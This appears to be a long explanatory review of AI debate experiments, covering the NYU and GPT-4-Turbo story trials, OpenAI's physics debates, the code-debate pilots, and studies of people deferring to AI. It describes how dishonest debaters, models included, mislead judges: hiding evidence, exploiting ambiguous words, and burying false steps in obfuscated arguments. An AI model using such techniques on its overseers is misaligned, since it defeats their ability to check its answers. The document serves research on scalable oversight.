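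Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better on average than they would have by answering 50% at the start and stopping. Judges in human consultancy averaged a score of −1.24 even though they were right 74% of the time, because confident mistakes lower the score sharply and every extra round lowers it further.

The researchers measured calibration by grouping final judgments into ten-point confidence bands. They compared the judges' average confidence in each band with how often they were right, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more judgments. The average gap was 11 points in human debate and 17 in human consultancy.

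Judges were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain. In human debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. A developer who trained a model only on these verdicts would reward the wrong answer about one time in eight. At confidence below 90%, judges of human debates tended to be too cautious, while judges of human consultancies were too confident.

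### Why judges chose wrong answers

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. One session could have several. The main ones were:

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side appealed to a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
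| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

These percentages come from few sessions. Based on the accuracy figures, judges reached about 24 wrong verdicts in human debate and 25 in human consultancy, so 46% is about eleven debates. The researchers also had to decide what a better debater or judge would have done, which is partly a matter of opinion.

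A debate about the story "The Avenger" shows what can happen when a judge stops early. The debaters argued over whether Robert, a being created to think with pure logic, feels anything about killing a man named Peter. The honest debater, who was defending the correct answer, said that he does and quoted a line about a tear on Robert's cheek. The opponent quoted Robert's claim to be a being of logic who does not understand hate, fear, joy or love. The judge found the honest debater's case weak and ended the debate there, assigning a 70% probability to the wrong answer. With one more round, the honest debater could have asked why a being without feelings would cry.

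In another 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the opening statements and after any change of mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more heavily. They had expected judges to continue because the penalty for doing so was small, but they had not accounted for the judges' own time and effort.

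In consultancy, the judge had to work out what the consultant had left out. One judge did so in a consultancy about "Muck Man," a story about people who let doctors alter their bodies for life on other planets. The consultant claimed that the main benefit was superhuman powers. Each quotation carried numbers showing its position in the story, so the judge could see that one ended partway through a sentence and kept asking for the rest. The missing text showed that few people wanted the alteration, and that a law let convicts shorten their sentences by undergoing it. The judge reached the correct answer after nine rounds. The researchers call this outcome unusual for a consultancy, and they expect hidden evidence to become harder to find with longer source material or experts who are better at concealing it.

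The researchers are more hopeful about the errors in debate because a more skilled honest debater would miss less evidence. But they acknowledge that training would also improve dishonest debaters. The error analysis cannot show which side would gain more.

Sometimes the debater defending the correct answer lost because they lied. In one debate, this debater invented a second woman in the story to explain a killing. The opponent showed that only one woman was present, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues had proposed that judges automatically vote against anyone caught lying. Michael and colleagues did not require this, because honest debaters can misread a story and a judge cannot always tell who is lying. Their judges usually punished obvious lies anyway.

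### Limits of the trial

The researchers collected data unevenly across conditions. Human debates began in February 2023, but the team designed the consultancy condition only in June and added GPT-4 in July. Some participants joined or left in between. When consultancies began, participants had months of experience with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant, which could have made debate look better than it was. On the other hand, the debate results include sessions from the first months, when everyone was still learning.

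The sessions were not fully independent either, because the team used several questions from each story and sometimes ran more than one debate on the same question. They found no clear sign that the story or question determined whether the judge was right. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained barely significant (p = 0.0487) after they adjusted for who was judging.

The trial also has limits as evidence about supervising advanced AI. The debaters' only built-in advantage was having read a short story. Judges had no strong opinions at the start, so the trial did not test whether debate can correct a firm but mistaken belief. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk about this trial and later ones, the speaker argued that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models can argue well enough, but cautioned that the trial's evidence came from a single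 domain.

The dishonest debaters may also have missed strategies that would have beaten honest opponents, in which case the 84% figure is too optimistic. Michael and colleagues could not rule this out by reading the transcripts. They would have had to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have exposed it.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

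A commenter on habryka's post thought the paper had oversold a mediocre result. The paper called debate "promising," but the commenter saw only a ten-point difference with wide error bars. The paper reported only one significant difference in accuracy among all the possible comparisons between the four conditions, and the commenter was not sure that it had corrected for multiple comparisons. The commenter blamed academic incentives to present every result as positive, but was glad that someone had run the study. Another reader objected that members of the same group had already published two negative results, with titles that said plainly that debate did not help.

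Michael replied that the authors considered the result positive and would have said so if they did not. They had not corrected for multiple comparisons, but they had chosen human debate against human consultancy as their main comparison because they expected a difference there. Michael also gave three reasons why a real benefit might look small in this trial:

- Each debate took about two person-hours, which kept the sample small.
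- The debaters' advantage came from a story that takes about half an hour to read, and debate should help more when the gap in knowledge is larger.
- A persistent judge could question a consultant for as long as they liked, so consultancy was a fairly strong comparison.

Judges of human debates made fewer errors than judges in consultancy (16% compared with 26%) while reading about a third less text. The statistical evidence is much stronger for the difference in length than for the difference in accuracy. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gain of about zero to 20 percentage points. Michael's argument about larger knowledge gaps is a prediction that this trial did not test.

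The authors also differed over how easily judges could improve. One wrote in the same discussion that more careful judging could raise accuracy in debates to at least 90%, and noted that this author and Michael had made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they had judged between them. Bowman, the senior author, saw no easy way to make the method reliable. After months of practice and discussion, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

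## Debates between language models, judged by trained annotators (2024)

In the NYU trial, judges did no better after a debate between two copies of GPT-4 than after questioning one copy alone. A few months later, Khan and colleagues ran a larger trial in which every debater was a language model, and debate helped. Judges picked the correct answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% on the naive baseline.

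The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which was among the strongest models available when the experiments ran, between November 2023 and January 2024. The results therefore describe models from that period, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### How the debaters chose their arguments

Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. In each round they wrote at the same time, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds. Their instructions were to open with a case that someone who hadn't read the story could follow, attack the opponent's case in the second round, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Without these instructions, debaters often repeated themselves or kept building their own case. The debaters could also make private notes before writing, including a list of lines they might quote.

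The debaters did not simply submit the first thing they wrote. Each argument was the most persuasive of 16 attempts, chosen as follows:

1. The debater wrote 16 versions of its argument for that round.
2. Software checked the quotations in each version against the story.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, read the debate so far with one version added and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. The opponent's argument for that round did not exist yet, so a stock sentence took its place.
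4. The version that produced the highest probability went into the debate.

In one story, a man from Earth named Gorb poses as an alien to get a job, and a debater had to argue that the narrator, Corrigan, does not admire him. The scoring model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after a version of the argument that quoted Corrigan's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb," and 95.4% after one that quoted him admitting that Gorb is clever, so the first version was the better choice. The procedure never used the correct answer, so it helped both honest and dishonest debaters find their most convincing case.

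A harder problem was that GPT-4-Turbo, whose training had encouraged honesty, tended to concede when it had to defend a wrong answer, even after instructions not to. Every concession revealed the right answer to the judge, so a debater that conceded easily would have made debate look more accurate than it was. Khan and colleagues therefore refined the instructions based on how often a debater won across both sides of a question, not how often the judge was right. They also gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the assigned answer. When they tried coaching the dishonest side in deception, it often admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

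### Word limits and the quote-checking tool

A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so a full session of either kind contained at most 900 words from the experts. The early pilots had not equalised text length, so debate might have won there only because its transcripts were longer.

The quote-checking tool searched the story for the exact words of each quotation a debater had marked, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It did not check unmarked quotations. Judges saw matching quotations in green and non-matching ones in yellow, and the instructions warned them to trust only the green ones. The tool could detect invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context, which only an opponent could expose.

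The researchers measured how much quotations mattered by using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Snippets had also been more useful than arguments in the 2022 trials. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. They did not test human judges with quotations alone, so their trial does not show how much the arguments contributed to the judges' 88% accuracy.

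### Training and selecting the judges

The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour throughout. They wanted fluent English speakers who reasoned well.

During a week of training, each recruit judged 24 easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*, split equally among the trial's conditions, and learned the correct answer after each one. In a second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories without feedback. The researchers then removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the others, along with everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low in quality, which left 21 judges.

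Selecting judges by their accuracy on the hard questions would have required an answer key, which a supervisor using debate in practice would not have. Such a supervisor could still train judges on easy questions with known answers, then check how often they agreed with each other on the hard ones. Khan and colleagues later compared the two methods and found that agreement and accuracy ranked the recruits in much the same order. Agreement is a riskier guide when most judges share the same mistaken belief, but these judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand.

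The researchers needed two attempts to teach judges to state their confidence honestly. During training, they first showed recruits a score that rewarded accurate confidence, much like the logarithmic score in the NYU trial. Many recruits misunderstood it and thought they should always claim to be as certain as possible. The researchers then removed the score, asked the judges to aim for calibrated confidence, and had them spend an hour or two on a calibration game from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

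### The test

After five weeks of pilots, each judge received 47 test questions to complete over four weeks. No two of the questions came from the same story. The trial had four conditions:

- **Static debate.** The judge read a finished debate and chose an answer.
- **Interactive debate.** The judge could write to the debaters after each of the first two rounds.
- **Static consultancy.** A copy of GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the judge read the finished exchange.
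- **Interactive consultancy.** The judge questioned the consultant directly.

Each judge saw any given question in only one condition, and the researchers rotated questions through the conditions so that each had a similar number of judgments. The models produced a new transcript every time, even when two judges had the same question in the same condition. Judges divided 100% between the two answers in steps of 5 points. They could give an answer at most 95% and could not choose 50%. They had to explain each decision in writing and did not learn whether they had been right.

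The researchers randomly assigned each consultant an answer to defend. If every judge had received equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, a judge who had believed the first several could have guessed that the rest were lying. Random assignment gave some judges more dishonest consultants than others, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

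The test produced 953 judgments. Debate beat consultancy in both the static form (p = 0.001) and the interactive form (p = 0.048), although the interactive result only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Pooling the two forms gives a rough estimate of 10 percentage points for the gain from debate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15. The real uncertainty is wider, because the same 21 people made all the judgments.

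The pilots strengthen the result. They used different questions, instructions and methods of choosing arguments, yet judges of static debates were right 86% to 92% of the time in every experiment. Debate also beat consultancy in every experiment that included both.

The 60% baseline came from a separate experiment in which judges made 480 judgments on 24 other questions, so the 28-point gain over it may partly reflect a difference in how hard the questions were. The 88% is close to the 89% that Pang and colleagues had measured for people who read the story, but Khan and colleagues used a narrower set of questions, on which they expected readers to score above 89%.

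### Letting judges ask questions

Judges were exactly as accurate in interactive debates as in static ones. The researchers found this surprising because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debaters toward whatever is still unclear.

The researchers did not establish why the judges' questions failed to help. Opponents may already raise most of the objections a judge would think of, leaving the judge little to add. The format may also have been too restrictive, since judges could write only twice and each reply was limited to 150 words. Debaters ignoring the judge is a less likely cause, because the researchers found that an unanswered question from the judge was behind only 5% of wrong verdicts across static and interactive debates combined.

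Each form of debate had only about 240 judgments, too few to rule out that questions raise or lower accuracy by around five points. The consultancy results are even weaker evidence about the value of questions, because the static version also contained questions, written by GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison was therefore between a human questioner and a model, and it showed no significant difference.

If the result holds, debate becomes easier to use, because a judge would only have to read a finished transcript, without waiting for the models to reply between rounds. Several people could also judge the same transcript.

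### Confident judgments and pooled votes

Judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancy, with lower (better) Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a judge gave to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores 0.1², or 0.01, while one who gives it 10% scores 0.9², or 0.81. Judges of debates tended to be underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their stated confidence implied.

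When Khan and colleagues kept only static debates that judges had decided with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Since judges were right in 88% of all the static debates, they must have been right in about 77% of the rejected ones, where their stated confidence was 70% or less.

At every confidence threshold the researchers tried, the verdicts that met the threshold were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. But at the 75% threshold, a third of the questions had no verdict, and those were likely the harder ones.

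NYU's judges had been right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. The two trials differed in too many ways to tell whether the calibration training caused the improvement. One difference was that the later judges could not claim more than 95% confidence, which ruled out the most extreme mistakes.

Pooling several judges' verdicts on each question worked better than rejecting verdicts, and no questions had to be dropped. Of the pooling methods the researchers tried, those that gave more weight to confident judges worked best. With up to six judges per question, these methods raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also helped in consultancy, but accuracy remained higher in debate.

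Each of those judges had read a different debate, though. Pooling may have helped because one judge noticed what another had missed, or because an honest debater who argued badly in one debate argued well in the next. If the second explanation is right, asking six people to read the same transcript would help much less. The researchers left open which explanation is right.

### Why judges chose wrong answers

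Of the 953 verdicts, 161 were wrong. For each wrong verdict, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled one or more causes of the error. The table lists the most common.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent properly | 26% | not applicable |
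| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer required a large inference or a guess | 14% | 4% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 9% | 1% |
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 74% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 0% or not recorded | 14% |

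The last two causes could arise only in consultancy. In debates, the usual problem was that the honest debater did not use a line that clearly supported its answer or refuted its opponent. Often it repeated an earlier quotation instead of finding a new one. Based on the overall error rates, judges reached about 58 wrong verdicts in debates, and poor quotations contributed to about 39 of them.

In a survey during the pilots, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding, which may explain why poor quotations did so much damage. Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful.

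Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, not the judges, limited accuracy. The NYU error analysis had supported the same conclusion, though less strongly. Neither analysis can show how a better dishonest debater would have replied to the missing quotations.

As at NYU, judges in consultancy struggled to tell whether a consultant was hiding contrary evidence or there was none to find. Some judges handled this much better than others, and judges' accuracy varied more in consultancy than in debate.

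### Why debate helped this time

Judges were about as accurate in consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo (78%) as they had been with GPT-4 at NYU (80%). Their accuracy in debates between models rose from 78% to 88%, so most of the change between the trials came from debate.

Choosing the best of 16 arguments cannot be the whole explanation, because debate also beat consultancy in the first pilot, without this selection. That pilot used the same version of GPT-4 as the NYU trial, and judges of static debates were right at least 86% of the time.

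Better instructions are a more plausible cause. Michael and colleagues had suspected that their instructions were not good enough, and their GPT-4 debaters repeated quotations and seldom answered each other. The later debaters had advice for each round, space for private notes and a reminder that repeating quotations would not help. In a separate experiment, people who judged weaker models were also less accurate, which fits the idea that debate needs competent debaters. But the role of the instructions remains conjecture, because nobody had human judges compare debates produced under the old and new instructions on the same questions.

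The fixed length probably mattered less. Khan and colleagues required three rounds partly because some NYU judges had ended debates too early, but NYU's debates between models already averaged 3.8 rounds.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. The NYU trial had few sessions with GPT-4, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of debate runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 10. A benefit as large as the one found later could therefore have gone undetected.

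The choice of task helped too. Before settling on story questions, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which a model judge had the same information as the debaters. On nine of ten standard tests, the judge did worse with a debate than a single model did alone. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also failed to help a weaker model, Claude 2, when no text was hidden from it. The researchers blamed the judges' limited reasoning, and noted that a judge who can work on a question alone may ignore the debate. They did not test these versions with human judges, so their human results apply only to questions where the debaters have a text that the judge cannot read.

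## Debates on physics and coding questions beyond the judge's skill

Judges in the story trials could understand any passage a debater quoted, but people supervising a more capable AI system may not understand the subject at all. Two research groups tried to reproduce that situation. At OpenAI, people debated physics in front of judges who knew little about it, and a dishonest debater could hide an error from even an expert opponent. The NYU group later asked people who could not program to judge debates about code, but stopped after two pilots because the models argued badly for wrong answers.

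### The physics debates

The OpenAI work began in 2019, before the story trials. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, a 2020 post, that they took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. They had also tried questions about a hidden text, but preferred physics because judges would have to reason with unfamiliar concepts.

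The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They first planned to collect many verdicts from Mechanical Turk workers, but the workers rushed. The researchers then switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still did not work reliably, so the researchers put statistics aside and worked on improving the rules. They published no accuracy figures. Barnes said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what the team did.

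Dishonest debaters often won by dodging questions and steering attention away from their weak points. The team therefore made debaters split their arguments into short claims. An opponent objected to one claim, the next round dealt only with that objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

Debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it displaces more water, but the tub does not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, it does not displace more water. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

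Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous statements. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved just after the ambiguous statement, so the copy's answer can't depend on which meaning becomes convenient later. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

### Errors that neither debater can find

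The new rules seemed to help, but the team then found a problem it could not fix. In their December 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps are false.

Their simplest example uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The debate could go like this:

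1. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors. Both debaters know from the test that this is false.
2. The dishonest debater divides the places where the smaller factor could lie into two equally likely ranges, and claims that neither range contains it. One of those claims must be false.
3. The honest debater has to challenge one range, but can only guess which.
4. The dishonest debater splits that range in two, and the honest debater guesses again.

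After ten splits, the honest debater has about one chance in a thousand of still being in the range that contains the factor. It may take hundreds more splits to reach a range small enough for the judge to check. By then the dishonest debater is almost certainly defending a true claim, and wins. The 2018 theorem avoided this problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the false step.

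The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because a sound argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument contains an error somewhere and admit to not knowing where. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated one that one debater calls probably sound and the other calls probably flawed. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell which it is, because those steps will almost certainly all be correct even in a flawed argument.

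Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why the quick test is easier to verify than a search for factors. The physics questions were harder. Barnes argued both sides of one about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The honest answer was that, without friction, the distances must be equal, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure differed between the pipes. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

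The team also worked out a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of those statements in the same way. In a worked example from formal logic, two layers produce four statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Adding more layers makes the error as hard to find as the debater likes.

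Honest arguments were also hard to judge. The team wrote out parts of two, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The two sides' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who does not know the subject.

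The evidence for the problem comes from a small group looking for flaws in their own debate rules. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can exploit the problem, and told a reader of the 2020 post that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The debates therefore show how a dishonest debater might win, but not how often this would happen.

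The story trials were unlikely to reveal the problem because a debater who suspects a false claim has only a few thousand words to search and can usually find the line that refutes it.

### Rules designed to cope with hidden errors

One remedy is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, as in the protocols from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024). This gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that a judge could settle a huge argument by looking at a small part of it.

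*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that is still short but no longer requires the honest opponent to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until a person judges the final claim. The prover gains when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

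Suppose one of the prover's 100 claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives every claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains very little.

However, an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only for "stable" arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part of a stable argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

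For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. Many mathematical proofs are chains of steps that must all be correct. With 100 such steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, Barnes said that it does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. The protocol stops a dishonest prover gaining from hidden errors, but it may reject a true answer if the only arguments for that answer are fragile. It is still unknown how many important questions have stable arguments.

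In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a newer protocol that explicitly rejects fragile arguments. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and otherwise picks a claim to challenge. If a debater falsely says that most papers support a conclusion and cites two thirds of them, at least a quarter of the cited papers don't support it, so a random pick exposes the lie at least one time in four. If the debater cites only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile. Under these rules honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 protocol discourages dishonesty only on average.

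None of this work tested the new protocols with human judges. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models with prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions, using larger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. The experiment did not test hidden errors, so it mainly shows that the protocol is difficult to train with models of that size. In the 2025 discussion, Irving hoped for more experiments with people and said that work since 2018 had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

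### Judging code without being able to program

The NYU group studied unskilled judges again in 2024, this time with language models as debaters. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges who had no programming experience but had all worked on the trial by Khan and colleagues. The judges saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would give. They could question the models and search the web.

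Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, with every judge completing two of each. The first pilot used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used much harder questions and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

| Pilot | Condition | Correct verdicts | Average probability given to the correct answer | Searches per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Debate | 8 of 10 | 75.5% | 1.6 |
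| First | Consultancy | 10 of 10 | 82% | 2.3 |
| Second | Debate | 8 of 10 | 65.5% | 1.9 |
| Second | Consultancy | 9 of 10 | 70% | 0.8 |

Debate did slightly worse in both pilots, though a difference of one or two verdicts in ten could easily be chance. More importantly, judges hardly ever reached a wrong verdict in consultancy.

One function in the first pilot counted the sentences that begin with the word "I," so the correct output for the input "Hello world" was 0. A consultant arguing for 1 talked about the function's "abstract logic" and its "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings," and the judge concluded that the consultant had no real evidence. Another judge worked through a function by hand, so at least some of the questions were within the judges' skill.

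The team chose harder questions for the second pilot because the judges had done so well in the first. But Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team had to remove those hints. On easy questions, it often refused anyway or switched to the correct answer. On hard ones, it defended wrong answers more readily, but the model defending the correct answer also made more mistakes.

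The researchers gave each model a step-by-step record of the code running and altered the dishonest side's copy to support its answer. This helped only a little. One consultant's argument for a wrong answer included the claim that 14 is less than 5.

The reported averages imply that seven consultants defended wrong answers, five in the first pilot and two in the second, and that none of them persuaded the judge. The one wrong verdict in consultancy came when the consultant was defending the right answer.

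Judges also used the search engine little, and some searched for names that they thought were part of Python but that the function's author had made up. This worried the team because a more skilful liar could invent false but consistent rules for how Python works, and a judge who could not program would need an outside source to catch that. One reader suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for.

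### The dishonest expert has to be convincing

The NYU team dropped the project in this form but did not count it as evidence against debate. A trial can test whether debate protects judges only if a dishonest expert can fool them when nobody argues back. If judges already see through a lone liar, an opponent has little to expose, and the trial cannot show what would happen with a better liar. The team had included consultancy partly to check whether a lone dishonest expert could fool the judges.

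Seven failed attempts are a small sample, but they suggest that these models were bad at deceiving judges. A consultant who fooled judges 40% of the time, as NYU's human consultants had in 2023, would fail seven times in a row only about 3% of the time. GPT-4 had also been bad at misleading judges as a consultant in the NYU trial, so its debates there were a weak test too.

Researchers could misuse such a check to explain away any result they disliked. The check is fairer if they decide in advance how often a lone dishonest expert must succeed, and apply that standard whether or not debate helps. The honest expert also has to know the correct answer, and in the second coding pilot the honest experts often did not.

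The team thought AI companies might be able to run a valid version with models that had not learned to refuse such requests, or with models trained to mislead. Models that are better at programming would make fewer mistakes when arguing the honest side, but the problem would remain if they still refused to defend a wrong answer.

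## Judges who know the AI is usually right (2025)

The consultants in the earlier trials were wrong half the time, but outside the laboratory people often consult AI systems that they know are usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told judges that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time," then tested whether simple kinds of help let the judges catch its mistakes.

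In the first of two studies, reading the model's arguments for both answers did not make judges more accurate overall, though it helped on the questions the model got wrong. In the second, people who spent about 20 minutes checking an answer online became more confident in it, even when it was wrong.

### Simple deference as a baseline

If a model is right on 75 of 100 questions, a judge who always accepts its answer is right 75% of the time without reading any of its reasoning. Recchia and colleagues compared their judges with this strategy of simple deference. It is hard to beat because, on questions with two possible answers, overruling the model improves accuracy only if the judge is right in more than half of those cases.

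But a judge who always defers to the AI is useless as a supervisor, because training the AI on that judge's verdicts would reward every answer, including the mistakes. A useful judge has to find the errors without rejecting too many correct answers.

Two biases could prevent this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it, as when a judge accepts a legal answer because a computer produced it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, as when a judge who has come to believe the answer looks up only cases that support it.

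Other research shows that automation bias depends partly on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

### A second look at an encouraging result

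An earlier paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), had suggested that people could do much better than defer to the AI. In its experiment, which Bowman led while at Anthropic, people answered four-option questions by chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY and had a five-minute limit, which was too short for reading the story.

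| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth person from each group who did far better than the others without help, because the experiment needed people who lacked the relevant knowledge or skill. The participants thought it had helped to cross-examine the model, for example by asking it for separate facts or restarting the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer.

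Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging pattern. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

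That strategy alone could produce a large gain. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60, for a score of about 55. The model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they get 40 + 36 = 76 right. That is well above the person's 55 and the model's 60, and the person gets there without examining any arguments. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

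The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't account for the QuALITY result, where the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. In QuALITY, people couldn't already know the answers because they hadn't read the stories, and they used the model to find passages that they could then check.

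### Study 1: arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know, to reduce the role of people's own knowledge. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers recruited 192 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers.

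The model was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. (One passage in the 2025 paper names GPT-4, but the methods section names GPT-3.5, as do Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter conference version.)

Each question went as follows:

1. The judge gave a probability for each answer.
2. Half of the judges, chosen at random, read two arguments that GPT-3.5 had written in advance, one for each answer.
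3. Every judge questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the web.
4. The judge gave final probabilities.

The instructions passed on the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. The median judge spent about seven minutes per question.

| Strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judges' first guess | 55% |
| After questioning the model, without the two arguments | 69% |
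| After questioning the model, with the two arguments | 73% |
| All judges after questioning the model | 71% |
| Always accepting the model's answer | 75% |

Talking to the model helped judges a great deal, but they would have done better to accept its original answers. The shortfall was statistically significant for all judges together (p = 0.007) and for those who saw no arguments (p = 0.003), but not for those who saw both (p = 0.37). This does not prove that the arguments helped, because Recchia and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved.

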